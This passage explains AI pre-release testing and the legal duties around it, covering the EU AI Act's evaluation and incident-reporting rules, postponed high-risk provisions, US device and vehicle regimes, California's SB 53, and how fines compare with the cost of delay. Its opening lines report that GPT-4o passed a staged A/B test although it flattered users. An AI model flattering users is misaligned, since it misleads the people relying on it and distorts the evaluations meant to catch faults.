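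The checks also have to measure the right thing. OpenAI's A/B test was a small staged release, and GPT-4o passed it because nobody was measuring flattery. After a large update, like the one behind Waymo's school-bus fault, the system should return to an early stage.

### Legal duties in the European Union and the United States

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, to reduce any serious risks to the public and to report serious incidents. These requirements have applied to new models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

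The Act also has detailed rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding on benefits. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, test for accuracy and monitor the systems after release. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The EU's separate rules for devices already cover medical AI and require a clinical evaluation and continuing surveillance. They also require manufacturers to issue public safety notices when they correct a fault, as Ren and colleagues note.

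No general federal law in the United States requires companies to test an AI system before release. Makers of medical devices usually need FDA clearance and must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. Carmakers certify their own vehicles but must recall defective ones, and companies that run self-driving cars must report certain crashes.

California has gone further for the largest AI developers. Since January 2026, a state law, SB 53, has required them to publish a safety framework, summarise their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Congress may override parts of such laws. Mowshowitz describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would replace a significant part of state law with federal rules.

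None of these general laws sets a minimum number of test cases or an acceptable failure rate. They affect the timing of a release mainly by changing how much a hidden fault will cost the developer. California's fines are capped at $1 million per violation, about the cost of ten days' delay in the example above. A company that earns billions of dollars a month would lose that much from a far shorter delay. A European fine of 3 per cent of turnover could be large enough to justify more testing, if someone discovers the fault.
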